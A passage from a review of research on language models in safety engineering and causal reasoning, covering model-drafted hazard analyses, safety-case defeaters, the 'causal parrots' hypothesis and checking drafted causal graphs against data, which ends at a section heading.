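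Neither study counted the unsafe control actions the model missed. Diemert and Weber couldn't have done so, because they chose each action themselves and asked the model only whether it was dangerous.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, try to prevent omissions with a program that creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. The language model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why none applies. But the model also drafts the control structure that the program uses to create the slots, so if the model leaves out a control action, the program creates none of the four slots for it.

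Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system. GPT-4o listed an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 183. Each control action has four slots, and each slot holds at most one unsafe control action, so Claude must have considered at least 46 control actions per system on average, while GPT-4o needed to consider only about 11. The study compared the number of items and the themes they covered, not their agreement with an expert analysis, so Claude's lists may be more complete or may just divide the same dangers more finely.

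When the researchers repeated the analysis with four of the models, the number of unsafe control actions usually changed little between runs. An analyst who reran one model might therefore wrongly conclude that its list was complete. Comparing different models would be more informative, but lists of sentences are harder to compare than arrows between named variables. For example, an early version of the program matched items by their labels, so it reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller.

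### Failure modes and risk ratings

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each part of a system could fail, with causes and effects, then score each failure for severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection. They often multiply the three scores to set priorities, so small scoring errors compound. Scores of 8, 3 and 5 give 120, but raising the last two by one point each gives 192, 60% higher.

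According to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), tools based on GPT models speed up drafting and suggest new failures, but their scores are inconsistent and people need to check them. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, 29 of them about FMEA and 10 about STPA. It reports similar recurring problems, including missed rare hazards, generic or duplicate entries and weak suggestions for reducing risk. Of the 90 papers, 26 discuss ideas without fully implementing them.

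Gangopadhyay and colleagues focus mainly on medical devices. An infusion pump can harm a patient through a software defect, but also through a wrongly entered dose, a misleading alarm or a nurse working under time pressure. Much of the relevant evidence is in manufacturers' private design files and complaint records, which are unlikely to be in a language model's training data. They propose a system that links each suggested hazard to its source documents and records an expert's decision about it. They also propose testing the system on unpublished devices and comparing its results with experts' own analyses, which would reveal missed hazards, but they report no such trial.

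The largest comparison with engineers' work comes from the car industry. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from industrial projects in which certified engineers had assessed one malfunction, a car producing drive force when it shouldn't, in different traffic situations. They tested nine language models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of the cases. Each model described what could happen and who was at risk, then rated how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how easily people could avoid it. A fixed table converts the three ratings into a risk class.

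Another language model, Qwen3.6-Max, compared the descriptions with the engineers' versions and scored them from 0 to 1. Its scores correlated strongly with certified engineers' ratings of 180 outputs. When the tested models received three worked examples and no instruction to reason step by step, they all scored above 0.95 for identifying the people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 for the causal chain leading to the accident. Wu and colleagues write that models generally do well at describing hazardous events, which is hard to reconcile with the low scores for causal chains.

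The models often left out details that affect the outcome, such as a bend or a slippery surface. In one example, the engineers described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a car on a straight road hitting the vehicle in front. The low score may be partly unfair, because the scenario as printed in the paper gives the distance but doesn't mention a hill. The model may have lost credit for not guessing that the road sloped.

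Wu and colleagues also wrote simple rules for the ratings, such as giving the highest severity whenever a pedestrian or cyclist is involved. The table shows F1 averaged over the possible ratings, so rare ratings count as much as common ones. The 18 model set-ups are the nine models, each with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

| Rating | Best model | Simple rules | Model set-ups that the rules beat, out of 18 |
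|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.51 | 0.44 | 12 |
| Exposure (how often the situation arises) | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Controllability | 0.22 | 0.15 | 13 |
| Final risk class | 0.26 | 0.17 | 5 |

Many of the errors came from misjudging controllability. In one case, a pedestrian crosses 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing down. The engineers considered the situation fairly easy to control and assigned class B, but the model gave it the worst controllability rating, which led to class D, the strictest. Ratings that are too lenient are more dangerous. Of the cases that belonged in classes A to C, the models wrongly placed 15% below the threshold for special safety requirements when they answered without step-by-step reasoning, and 41% when they used it.

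A text can also resemble an expert's without being as sound. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared systems engineering documents written by models with documents written by experts. They scored as very similar on an automatic measure of text similarity, but a manual comparison showed that the models fixed requirements too early, gave unsupported estimates and specified too much.

### Finding objections to a safety case

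Some researchers give language models the narrower task of finding defeaters in a safety case that people have written. *CoDefeater* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on two cases with a total of 123 known defeaters. One case is about the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, from its own beams, and the other is about whether a drone's battery will last through a mission. GPT-3.5 received one claim at a time and no other information about the systems.

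Two of the researchers compared GPT-3.5's answers with the known defeaters. The model fully matched more than half of them, partly matched more than a third and missed 17. It also suggested five new defeaters for the drone, including repeated dodging of birds, which do attack drones. Unlike the STPA studies, this study measures recall, but it doesn't report what share of the model's suggestions were worthless. Some were far-fetched, such as objections about budgets.

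The missed defeaters often challenged an unstated assumption behind the claim. One claim about the collider relied on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since a similar signal from elsewhere could make the system appear to be working. GPT-3.5 did not produce this defeater, so in causal terms it missed a second possible cause of the reading.

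Graydon and Lehman, who work at NASA, are sceptical of such tests in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025). They point out that the published examples predate the models' training cut-offs, so a model may be reproducing its training data. Some studies only quiz models on notation. For example, in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024), Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues asked the model 22 questions about one way of writing safety cases, and Graydon and Lehman note that online manuals contain the answers to this kind of quiz. They also ask whether a checklist of common defeaters would help people just as much, which researchers could easily test.

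The later *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports that reviewers assessed 171 defeaters that GPT-4 generated for the collider and for a car's adaptive cruise control. About 52% were specific about what was wrong, where and why, and about 5% could not be repaired. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the method while developing safety cases and adopted about 32% of the suggestions.

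Raising objections is an easier test for a language model than giving a complete causal account, because a reviewer can judge each objection separately and a partial list is still useful. If a model finds 50 of the 100 real weaknesses in a safety case, the engineers can fix those 50, but a hazard analysis that finds 50 of 100 hazards can't support the claim that the engineers have identified all the key ones. Viger adds that a false objection creates false doubt, which leads to excessive caution rather than an unsafe system.

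This last argument is too optimistic, because weak objections can also create false confidence. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of superficial, "confidence-inflating" defeaters. A team that answers 50 easy objections may appear to have examined its safety case thoroughly even though a serious flaw remains. *Defeater Cards* therefore recommends a written rationale for including or dismissing each defeater.

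Telling superficial defeaters from serious ones is difficult for people too. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed two reviewers' ratings of Viger's defeaters. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewers gave the same rating to 42 of the 75 explanations (56%) of why a cruise-control defeater mattered. Because both rated most defeaters highly, they would have agreed about 57% of the time by chance, so kappa was −0.02. Kappa was at most 0.44 across both safety cases and all three parts of a defeater.

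Rohlinger and colleagues then trained classifiers on defeaters that the reviewers had rated alike and tested them mainly on defeaters that the reviewers had rated differently. They report an average F1 of 0.84 for their preferred version, but they seem to have counted a rating as correct if it matched either reviewer's. Neither reviewer gave the disputed defeaters the lowest of the three ratings for what was wrong or why, so whenever one chose the middle rating and the other chose the top one, either answer would count as correct. Against each reviewer separately, F1 was between 0.43 and 0.69. The classifier also gave the top rating to 86 of the 92 explanations, so it would do little to help an engineer decide which defeaters to read first.

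### Influence diagrams from written problems

Decision analysts face a similar task when they turn a written problem into an influence diagram. *DeLLMa* found that asking language models directly for a decision under uncertainty can give poor results, especially for complex problems. *LAMDA* has the model build a diagram first, prompting it for the decisions, uncertain factors, values and the links between them. The workflow then checks the output and has the model regenerate faulty parts.

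The researchers tested the workflow on a new dataset of typical decision problems under risk. It identified the key factors and relationships well, and led to better decisions than the same kind of language model made alone or with step-by-step reasoning. This is evidence that an explicit causal model can help a language model, but good decisions don't prove that every causal link in the model is correct.

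In the earlier example of 1,000 attacks, a ban on AI assistants would prevent 50 or 170 successful attacks, depending on the direction of one arrow in the causal graph. If each successful attack costs $10,000, the ban saves $500,000 or $1.7 million. A ban that costs $300,000 is worthwhile either way, so a test based on the decision wouldn't reveal the wrong arrow. If the ban costs $1 million, it is worthwhile only if it prevents 170 attacks. Checking a graph's form can catch a loop or a missing value, but it wouldn't catch the wrong arrow, because both graphs are valid DAGs.

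Starting from a written problem is also easier than drafting a threat model from nothing, because the problem usually mentions the factors that matter. The researchers applied LAMDA to disease control experts' discussions of a hypothetical pandemic, and a talk on *LAMDA* describes an extension that combines opinions from several sources. When the input is expert discussion, the experts supply most of the causal knowledge and the language model organises it. A team that already has minutes from an expert workshop could use a language model in this way without relying on it to know the field.

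### Seeing the draft first

Language models produce many plausible items in engineering, as in medicine, but are less reliable at judging which ones are important. The evidence about completeness is weaker in engineering. Most of the medical studies compared the models' output with lists or graphs that experts had already made, so omissions such as race in the statin graphs were easy to find. In the STPA studies, analysts saw the model's output first and judged whether each part was acceptable. This measures precision but not recall, and it may make the raters lenient, as the satellite scenario suggests. Graydon and Lehman stress that supervising a model's output is a different task from doing the analysis, and that nobody knows how well people do it.

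If analysts make their own list before they see the model's, the overlap gives a rough estimate of what both have missed. In Viger's study with practitioners, people alone found about 23% of the defeaters and the model alone found about 30%. Suppose that these are shares of all the defeaters found, that both found the remaining 47%, and that they worked independently. Out of every 100 defeaters, people then found 70 and the model found 77. People found 47 of the model's 77, or 61%, so their 70 should be about 61% of the true total:

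70 / 0.61 ≈ 115

About 15 more defeaters would then remain undiscovered for every 100 found. The real number is probably higher, because people and models both tend to find the obvious objections. Practitioners in Viger's study found the suggestions especially useful as a check after a first pass, and working in that order also makes this estimate possible.

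## Whether the errors come from surface association

Language models may find the obvious hazards and objections first because people write about those most. How often people write about something could also explain many of the mistakes in the models' causal graphs. Training text contains sentences such as "smoking causes lung cancer" thousands of times, and a model could learn to repeat them without learning anything else about smoke or lungs. The arrows it draws would then reflect surface association and be right only where the text is right.

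Three predictions follow from this hypothesis:

- Models should be more accurate on causal claims that appear more often in their training text.
- They should be less sure of a true claim if the reverse claim is also common.
- They should do badly on relations that are new, or that hold only in some circumstances, because the text contains no ready answer.

### The "causal parrots" argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known version of the hypothesis in *Causal Parrots*. One of their examples is that air gets colder with altitude. A scientist could discover this by measuring temperature and altitude in many places, but it is also on Wikipedia. Because people write down causal facts, a system that only learns which words go together can still pick up some of them. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only when the relevant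 fact was in its training data and repeating it was the best way to predict the text.

They didn't prove this. Proving it would require tracing the facts to their source in the training data and showing that repeating them minimised the training error, which they consider close to infeasible. They tested only whether models answer causal questions correctly, and the models of the time gave mixed results.

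One of their experiments counts against the strict form of the conjecture. They described short causal chains between invented things called "quab", "blaong" and "wahrg", then asked what caused what. GPT-4 answered all six questions correctly. It may have seen some of the study's questions before, since an earlier version of the paper was public. If it had not seen these six, it must have combined the links stated in the prompt, because it had no facts about the invented things to recall.

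Drafting a graph from variable names is a different task because the prompt states no links to combine. The model has to get the links from what it learned in training, so the weaker claim that it mostly recalls them remains plausible.

### Tests with nothing to recall

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, removed domain knowledge from the test. Each question in their benchmark, Corr2Cause, lists the correlations among a few variables with names like A, B and C, and the model must decide whether a causal claim has to be true. For example, if A and C each correlate with B but not with each other, and there are no hidden variables, B must be a collider, so "A directly causes B" follows. If A and C are instead correlated, but independent given B, the claim doesn't follow, because A directly causes B in only some of the Markov equivalent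 graphs that fit these correlations.

All 17 models that Jin and colleagues tested did little better than guessing. Further training on similar questions helped, but the improvement was fragile because the models had learned patterns in the wording. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) reports that one trained model's F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.55 when the questions were reworded, and another's fell from 0.86 to 0.47 when the variables were renamed.

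Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar then tested two reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. They tried both a single prompt and a sequence of four prompts that took the model through the stages of the PC algorithm. F1 here measures how well a model identifies the claims that must be true.

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1, one prompt | 0.65 |
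| o3-mini, one prompt | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek-R1, four prompts | 0.80 |
| o3-mini, four prompts | 0.84 |

Both reasoning models date from early 2025 and are far behind today's best models. The comparison with GPT-4 isn't entirely fair, because even the single prompt listed the steps of the algorithm. Still, a model that could only repeat causal facts would gain nothing from those steps, since the questions contain no facts about the world.

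However, high scores on public tests of causal reasoning may come from surface patterns in the questions. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and Murray, 2026) examines CLadder, a widely used program that has generated such questions since 2023, and finds superficial patterns that predict the answers. When Clarke and colleagues deleted large parts of the text that were essential for the reasoning, many commercial models scored almost as well. They conclude that the models most likely learned the patterns from earlier output of the same program. Corr2Cause has been public for just as long, so it needs the same deletion test before anyone treats a high score on it as proof of reasoning.

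### Counting claims in the training text

To test the first two predictions directly, researchers need to know what a model has read, but most companies keep their training data private. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, used OLMo and BLOOM, two models of about 7 billion parameters each with public, searchable training data. The first version of the paper, released in 2024 as *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, describes the experiments in detail.

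Feng and colleagues searched for sentences of the form "A causes B". In OLMo's training data, "smoking causes lung cancer" appears 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" appears 99 times. Across the two collections, correct claims were on average 12 times as common as incorrect ones.

They then asked the models about pairs of variables from six causal graphs, including four small medical ones and one about car insurance. They grouped the claims by frequency and compared each group's average F1. The rank correlation between frequency and F1 was 0.9 for both models, where 1 would mean that F1 rose with every increase in frequency. The correlation ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 on two other collections of causal claims, where the models only had to choose the causal direction.

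The ordinary correlations were less consistent, ranging from 0.07 to 0.80, so extra mentions did not always bring a proportional gain. Averaging over groups also hides variation among individual claims, and probably makes frequency look like a better predictor than it is for any single claim.

The second prediction also held. Feng and colleagues measured a model's confidence in a true claim by how often it answered yes when they repeated the question. In the six graphs, confidence tended to be lower where the reverse claim was more common relative to the true one, with correlations of −0.83 for OLMo and −0.66 for BLOOM.

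None of this shows that frequency causes accuracy, because the two could have a common cause. People write more about causal relations that are well known and easy to understand, such as smoking causing cancer. A model that had learned the mechanisms behind such relations, such as how smoke damages the lungs, would also do best on them.

The counts are also imperfect. An exact search misses paraphrases such as "smokers are more likely to develop tumours". A looser search for the same words in order finds false matches, for example by counting a passage that names smoking among "the causes of lung cancer" as a match for "lung cancer causes smoking".

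### Planting invented claims

To deal with these problems, Feng and colleagues made up 100 causal relations between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted them into 100,000 ordinary documents, and trained OLMo further on these documents. Each relation appeared 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times. Because the words mean nothing, no relation could be more familiar or plausible than another.

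F1 rose at every step, and its correlation with frequency was 0.94. That figure comes from only four points and just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Accuracy's correlation with frequency was 0.97, which is significant at that threshold.

In two further experiments, every correct claim appeared 1,000 times and the researchers added up to 1,000 contradictions. In one, the contradictions were reversed claims, and the model's confidence generally fell as their number grew (correlation −0.91), although it rose at one of the three steps. In the other, they were denials, such as "X does not cause Y", and confidence fell at every step (correlation −0.89).

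These experiments are the best evidence for the hypothesis, because the researchers set the frequencies themselves. They show that repetition alone can teach a model a causal claim and that contradiction can weaken it. They don't show that models learn causal relations only in this way. Even a person could learn that blaonges cause golonekes only by being told, so no other kind of knowledge could help in the experiment.

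Reversed claims also don't explain every error. Feng and colleagues suggest that these claims may be why models still make mistakes about very common relations, using smoking as the example. But only 99 of 13,751 sentences, or 0.7%, were reversed. A program that answered by picking one of those sentences at random would get the direction right more than 99% of the time.

The results may also not carry over to much larger models. If a 7-billion-parameter model needs 1,000 repetitions, a larger one might need far fewer, or might infer an unfamiliar relation from related facts. The revised paper concludes that models have a limited ability to generalise to new or rare causal relations. Its evidence for the role of frequency comes from two small models and mostly everyday relations. Many relations in an AI threat model are newer and more specialised than those.

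### The order of words and events

A model can also pick up a false causal relation from text that contains no causal claims. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on descriptions that gave only the order of fictional events, which had names like "event5". They then tested whether the model would identify the true causes, using two wordings for the same relation. In the table, X is the cause and Y is the effect.

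| Wording in training | Right when the test wording is "X causes Y" | Right when it is "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| Cause first, such as "X preceded Y" | 93% | 2% |
| Effect first, such as "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

The model had learned to go by which name came first in a sentence and ignored what the sentence meant. Mixing up the word order in only 10% of the training data reduced this effect, but the model then began to treat "X happened before Y" as evidence that X caused Y, which is the post hoc fallacy.

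The model also had trouble learning from statements that do imply causation, such as "if it had not rained, the sidewalk would not have been wet". Larger versions of Llama 2 were no better at this. Joshi and colleagues conclude that models may not infer much causal knowledge beyond what their training text states explicitly.

The model drew its conclusions from surface features of the text. This differs from parroting because no sentence had stated those conclusions. In AI risk analysis, such a model might read that phishing increased after the release of an AI assistant and draw a causal arrow from the release to the increase.

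The order of events also matters when the text is in the prompt. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* (2024) reports that models rely heavily on the order in which a story tells its events, and do well when that order matches the causal one. Incident reports often begin with the damage and work back to the cause, so a model that drafts a graph from them may reverse some arrows. The same study found that models reason more reliably when first prompted to write out the causal graph.

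Data in the prompt can mislead a model too. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) trained language models on artificial worlds in which the raw correlation between two variables has the opposite sign from the true effect. Adding more experimental data to the training didn't fix the models' predictions about interventions. The models copied the sign of the correlation as long as the prompt contained observational data, and did much better when Xun removed that data. An analyst who pastes the incident database from the phishing example into a prompt might therefore get an arrow showing that AI makes attacks less successful.

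### Relations that depend on context

The third prediction concerns relations that hold only in some circumstances. For example, monsoon rain can flood a city with poor drains, but a drizzle probably won't flood a city with good ones. A model that only repeated "rain causes flooding" would give the same answer in both cases.

Feng and colleagues took well-supported causal relations from two databases and had GPT-4o write five situations that would strengthen each relation and five that would weaken it. Thirteen people judged the relations in these situations and mostly agreed with GPT-4o. The table covers one of the databases and shows how often three of the models answered that a relation held.

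| Model | No context | Strengthening context | Weakening context |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo (7 billion parameters) | 89% | 99% | 62% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 88% | 95% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 99.8% | 60% |

All three models changed their answers in the right direction, which a model relying only on surface association would not do. It is harder to tell whether they changed them enough, because a "yes" in a weakening context isn't always wrong. Drizzle, for example, can still cause a little flooding. In addition, GPT-4o wrote the contexts, so some may state outright that the effect is unlikely.

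Models have more trouble when the evidence in a prompt contradicts common sense. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compared models' yes-or-no answers with their internal activity. On such prompts, the researchers could often read the answer the evidence supported from the model's internal activity, even though its actual answer was weak or misleading. In those cases, the model has processed the evidence but doesn't use it properly in its answer.

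Pointing models to the evidence seems to reduce their errors. In *METER* (2026), a benchmark of causal questions about given texts, models were more accurate and made fewer unfounded or contradictory claims when the prompt included the relevant passages separately. Reversed answers may be harder to prevent because, as *METER* notes, they contain the same words as the evidence and so look very similar to it.

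### Nine models and 20 negative controls

If models rely on surface association, they should also see causation where there is none when two variables sound related. Gao, Lin and Hu (2026) tested this in *CausalNHANES* with negative controls, questions where the right answer is that no causal relationship exists. They based their benchmark on a large US health survey and gave each of nine models 60 main tasks and 20 negative controls. The models included Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and the much older GPT-4o.

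Every model failed at least one negative control. Gao and colleagues had planned to disqualify any model that failed one and rank the rest, so they had none left to rank. They conclude that models lack genuine causal reasoning and rely on pattern-matching that "overfit[s] to epidemiological vocabulary".

Passing all 20 controls is a strict standard. A model that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, passes with probability:

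0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So it would fail almost two times out of three. Even a model that is right 99% of the time would fail 18% of the time. The rule also treats a model that makes one mistake the same as one that makes 20.

All nine models failed, which suggests that some of them were less than 95% accurate on these questions. If each model were right 95% of the time and all their errors were independent, the chance of nine failures would be only about 2%, compared with 31% at 90% accuracy. This evidence is limited, because models tend to share errors and a single badly designed control could have made all nine fail.

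The result is not enough to conclude that the errors come from pattern-matching. To show that vocabulary is responsible, researchers would have to change the vocabulary while keeping the causal facts the same, for example by describing the same variables in plain language. If the false claims then disappeared, the explanation would be much more convincing, because a general tendency to say yes would produce the same failures with any vocabulary. Passing all 20 controls does not show causal reasoning either, since a program that always answered "no causal relationship" would pass them too.

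Gao and colleagues also call the weakness "architectural" because it appears in both Chinese and Western models. That rules out country of origin as an explanation. But all nine models tested are language models, so the study had no other kind of system to compare them with.

### Other explanations for the same errors

The errors could instead come from ambiguous variables. Earthquake, one of the small classic networks, includes the variables "John calls" and "Mary calls", for two neighbours who phone when they hear a burglar alarm. When Zečević and colleagues asked GPT-4 about these variables, it replied that it didn't know who John and Mary were. That answer is sensible but doesn't match any arrow in the graph, and the researchers left GPT-4's results for that network out of their scores.

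Unclear descriptions probably matter in larger graphs too. Kumar and colleagues found that the weakest of their 12 models did better on a river ecology graph with plain descriptions than the best one did on a graph about an industrial coal gasifier. But clarity isn't the whole explanation, because models also did fairly well on the COVID-19 graph, which has coded variable names and many acronyms. This may be because the concepts behind the codes are so widely known, which would help a model whether it relied on surface association or had an ordinary understanding of the disease.

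The wording of the question also greatly affects the answers. Kumar and colleagues compared two ways of asking about the same pairs of variables in four graphs. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B about each direction separately, it found 8% of the true arrows. When they had it choose between the two directions and no arrow, it found 80%, but added so many false arrows that the graph was worse overall. In the largest graph, it never correctly chose an arrow from the second variable to the first. What the model had learned about the variables was the same in both tests, so these differences must come from how it responds to the format.

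Many models also tend to say yes. Zečević and colleagues noticed that two older models sometimes answered yes to every question about causal chains, which was enough to score 75%. The models that Kumar and colleagues tested accepted arrows that skipped a mediator or pointed backwards 8 to 12 percentage points more often than other false arrows. A tendency to say yes would, by itself, lead models to accept every kind of false arrow at the same rate. It could therefore explain many of their errors but not this gap, which suggests that models are more easily misled when the variables really are related.

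Some apparent errors may come from different definitions of the outcome. If an analyst asks whether AI use causes "success", a model might answer as if this meant that someone opens the message, when in the reference graph it means that the attacker gets paid. An arrow can be correct under one definition but not the other. A model's answer may also differ from the graph on whether an effect is direct, because that depends on which steps the graph's designer included.

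Pressure to be helpful might also contribute to the errors. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that models are less cautious about causal claims in some contexts than in others. It notes that most benchmarks supply all the information needed for an answer, so they measure how well a model carries out an inference but not whether it recognises that the information is insufficient. That ability matters a great deal when deciding whether to draw an arrow in a causal model.

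Finally, the reference answers may be wrong. Language models had an early success on a collection of 108 cause-and-effect pairs, but its creators don't guarantee that all the answers are correct. One pair is the week of measurement and the protein content of cows' milk, and it is hard to say what it would mean for a week to cause anything. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that some of the "false" arrows in their study may be real, since each graph reflects one group's choices. The Alzheimer's graph is a likely example, because laboratory research supported an arrow that all five experts had left out.

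These explanations are compatible with surface association, and several could apply to the same wrong arrow, but they require different remedies. Clearer definitions help when a variable is ambiguous, but not when the model has read a claim too often. Asking the question in several ways can expose an error caused by the question's format. It is less likely to expose a widespread false belief, because the model may repeat the belief every time.

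### When recall is good enough

An analyst who wants the arrow from smoking to lung cancer need not care whether the model recalled it or worked it out. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) argues that a model learns a good deal about how the world works by learning the patterns in scientific writing, because that writing is largely about causes and effects and the people who produce it usually understand what they are describing. The 12-to-1 ratio of correct to incorrect claims in the data that Feng and colleagues searched supports this view, at least for familiar relations.

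People rely on recall too. Few epidemiologists have studied smoking and lung cancer themselves, and most would draw an arrow from one to the other because they trust the literature. But an epidemiologist can usually weigh the evidence behind a claim, whereas a model may respond to how often it has seen the claim. In the experiment with invented words, the model learned more from 1,000 copies of a sentence than from 10, although the extra copies added no evidence. This is a particular problem in a young field like AI risk, where hundreds of articles may repeat a warning from a single report.

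Remembering what people have written is also likely to help models more with suggesting arrows than with ruling them out. People often write that one thing causes another, but they seldom write that the week of the year doesn't cause lung cancer. A causal graph needs both kinds of knowledge, because leaving out an arrow is also a causal claim. This could help explain why models draw so many extra arrows. In 68 of the 72 combinations of model and graph that Kumar and colleagues tested, recall (the share of true arrows that the model included) was higher than precision (the share of the model's arrows that were true).

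## Checking a drafted graph against data

The arrows that a graph leaves out are the part that data can test. If two variables have no arrow between them, the graph implies that they are independent under certain conditions, and an analyst with enough records can check whether they are.

### What a missing arrow predicts

Statisticians find these conditions with a rule called d-separation. A path between two variables is any sequence of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. Holding a variable fixed means comparing only cases where it has the same value. This blocks every path through the variable, except paths on which it is a collider. A collider already blocks its path, and holding it or one of its effects fixed removes that block. If holding a set of variables fixed leaves every path between two others blocked, those two should then be independent.

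In the chain AI use → message → success, the only path between AI use and success runs through the message. So the graph predicts that AI use makes no difference among equally convincing messages. Suppose 1,000 attacks turn out like this, with each cell showing how many succeed:

| | Convincing message | Unconvincing message | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 120 of 400 (30%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 125 of 500 (25%) |
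| Without AI | 60 of 200 (30%) | 15 of 300 (5%) | 75 of 500 (15%) |

Attackers with AI succeed more often overall, but not when compared with attackers whose messages are equally convincing, so the graph passes. If AI also helped them write malware, their success rate with convincing messages might be 40%. The graph would then fail, because it has no direct arrow from AI use to success.

Passing an independence test doesn't show that the arrows point the right way, since Markov equivalent graphs predict the same independences. It also doesn't show that every arrow is needed. A graph that connects every pair of variables predicts no independences, so this kind of test can't reject it. *Drawing and Analyzing Causal DAGs with DAGitty* (2015), the manual for a program that lists a graph's testable predictions, notes that graphs with fewer arrows are generally easier to falsify. Language models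 tend to draw too many arrows, which makes their drafts less accurate and harder to refute.

A failed test doesn't show which arrow is wrong. Suppose every arrow in the chain is correct, but the graph omits attacker skill, which leads to better messages and also to more frequent success. AI use and skill then both affect the message, which makes it a collider. Among convincing messages, the ones written without AI come from more skilled attackers on average, so AI use seems to reduce the attacker's chance of success and the test fails. An analyst might respond by adding a direct arrow from AI use to success, when the graph is actually missing a variable for skill.

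The full phishing graph connects six of its ten pairs of variables, so it makes four predictions of this kind:

- Skill and message are independent, holding AI use fixed.
- AI use and success are independent, holding skill and message fixed.
- Skill and database record are independent, holding AI use and success fixed.
- Message and database record are independent, holding AI use and success fixed.

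Three of the four involve attackers' skill. If nobody has measured that skill, the analyst can test only the last one, and testing it can't show whether AI helps attackers only through their messages.

### Four graphs and 20 patients

Singh, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Models with Tiny Data*, tested graphs drawn by experts and language models in this way. They studied 20 people with dementia in rural and Indigenous communities in Minnesota and Ontario, using nine binary variables. The outcome was life-space, meaning how far and how often a person moves around at home and in the community. The other eight variables were the burden on the caregiver, the numbers of non-routine and challenging days, the type of community, and the sex and education of both patient and caregiver.

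Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 each proposed arrows five times, with a weight for each arrow. The researchers averaged the weights and built one graph per model. They added the highest-weighted arrows first and skipped weak arrows and any that would have closed a loop.

The three graphs shared six arrows. Four run from community type, non-routine days, the caregiver's education and the patient's life-space to the caregiver's burden. The other two run from community type and challenging days to life-space. The experts agreed with five of these but reversed the arrow between life-space and burden. Singh and colleagues suggest that the experts treated life-space as the final outcome, whereas the models treated burden as the final outcome. Life-space and burden could also affect each other over time.

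The models mostly ignored sex and education, which the experts considered important causes. Similarly, the statin graphs left out race, and the Alzheimer's graph was missing arrows from sex.

The researchers then listed every independence that each graph implies when at most one other variable is held fixed. They checked each one against the patient data with a G-test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if the variables were independent.

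| Graph | Independences implied | Share compatible with the data | Share of all incompatible independences that the graph implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 113 | 73% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45 | 67% | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 45 | 73% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 | 23 | 70% | 33% |
| Arrows shared by the three models | 31 | 68% | 48% |

The experts' graph makes many more predictions, partly because it includes more variables. Singh and colleagues conclude that none of the graphs is compatible with the data.

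The experts' 73% should be compared with the share of all possible independences that were compatible with the data. Nine variables form 36 pairs, and an analyst can test each pair alone or with one of the other seven variables held fixed, which makes 288 possible independences. About 31 of the experts' 113 were incompatible with the data, and these were 53% of all the incompatible ones. The total was therefore about 58, which leaves about 230 of the 288, or 80%, compatible. An analyst who picked independences at random would, on average, have done slightly better than the experts. Random picks would also have done slightly better than the models' shared graph. Its six variables allow 75 independences, of which about 72% were compatible, compared with 68% of those the graph implies.

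These results are weak evidence about who understands dementia care better, because tests on only 20 patients can easily miss a real relationship. According to figures from the researchers' Starling Lab, half of the caregivers were above the education threshold and nine of the 20 patients had a high life-space score. If six of those nine had the more educated caregivers, high scores would be twice as common in that group (6 of 10 compared with 3 of 10). But the G-test statistic would be only 1.85, and it has to exceed 3.84 to count as evidence against independence. With the same proportions among 100 patients, the statistic would be 9.24.

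Holding a third variable fixed makes the groups even smaller. Only seven of the patients were women, so a test among women splits seven people across four combinations of the other two variables.

The other methods had the same problem. One deleted arrows from each graph when they didn't improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity, leaving fewer than three arrows. Another, which used data alone, found three associations but couldn't determine the direction of any of them. With so few patients, an analyst can't conclude that a deleted arrow was wrong.

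### How many failures to expect

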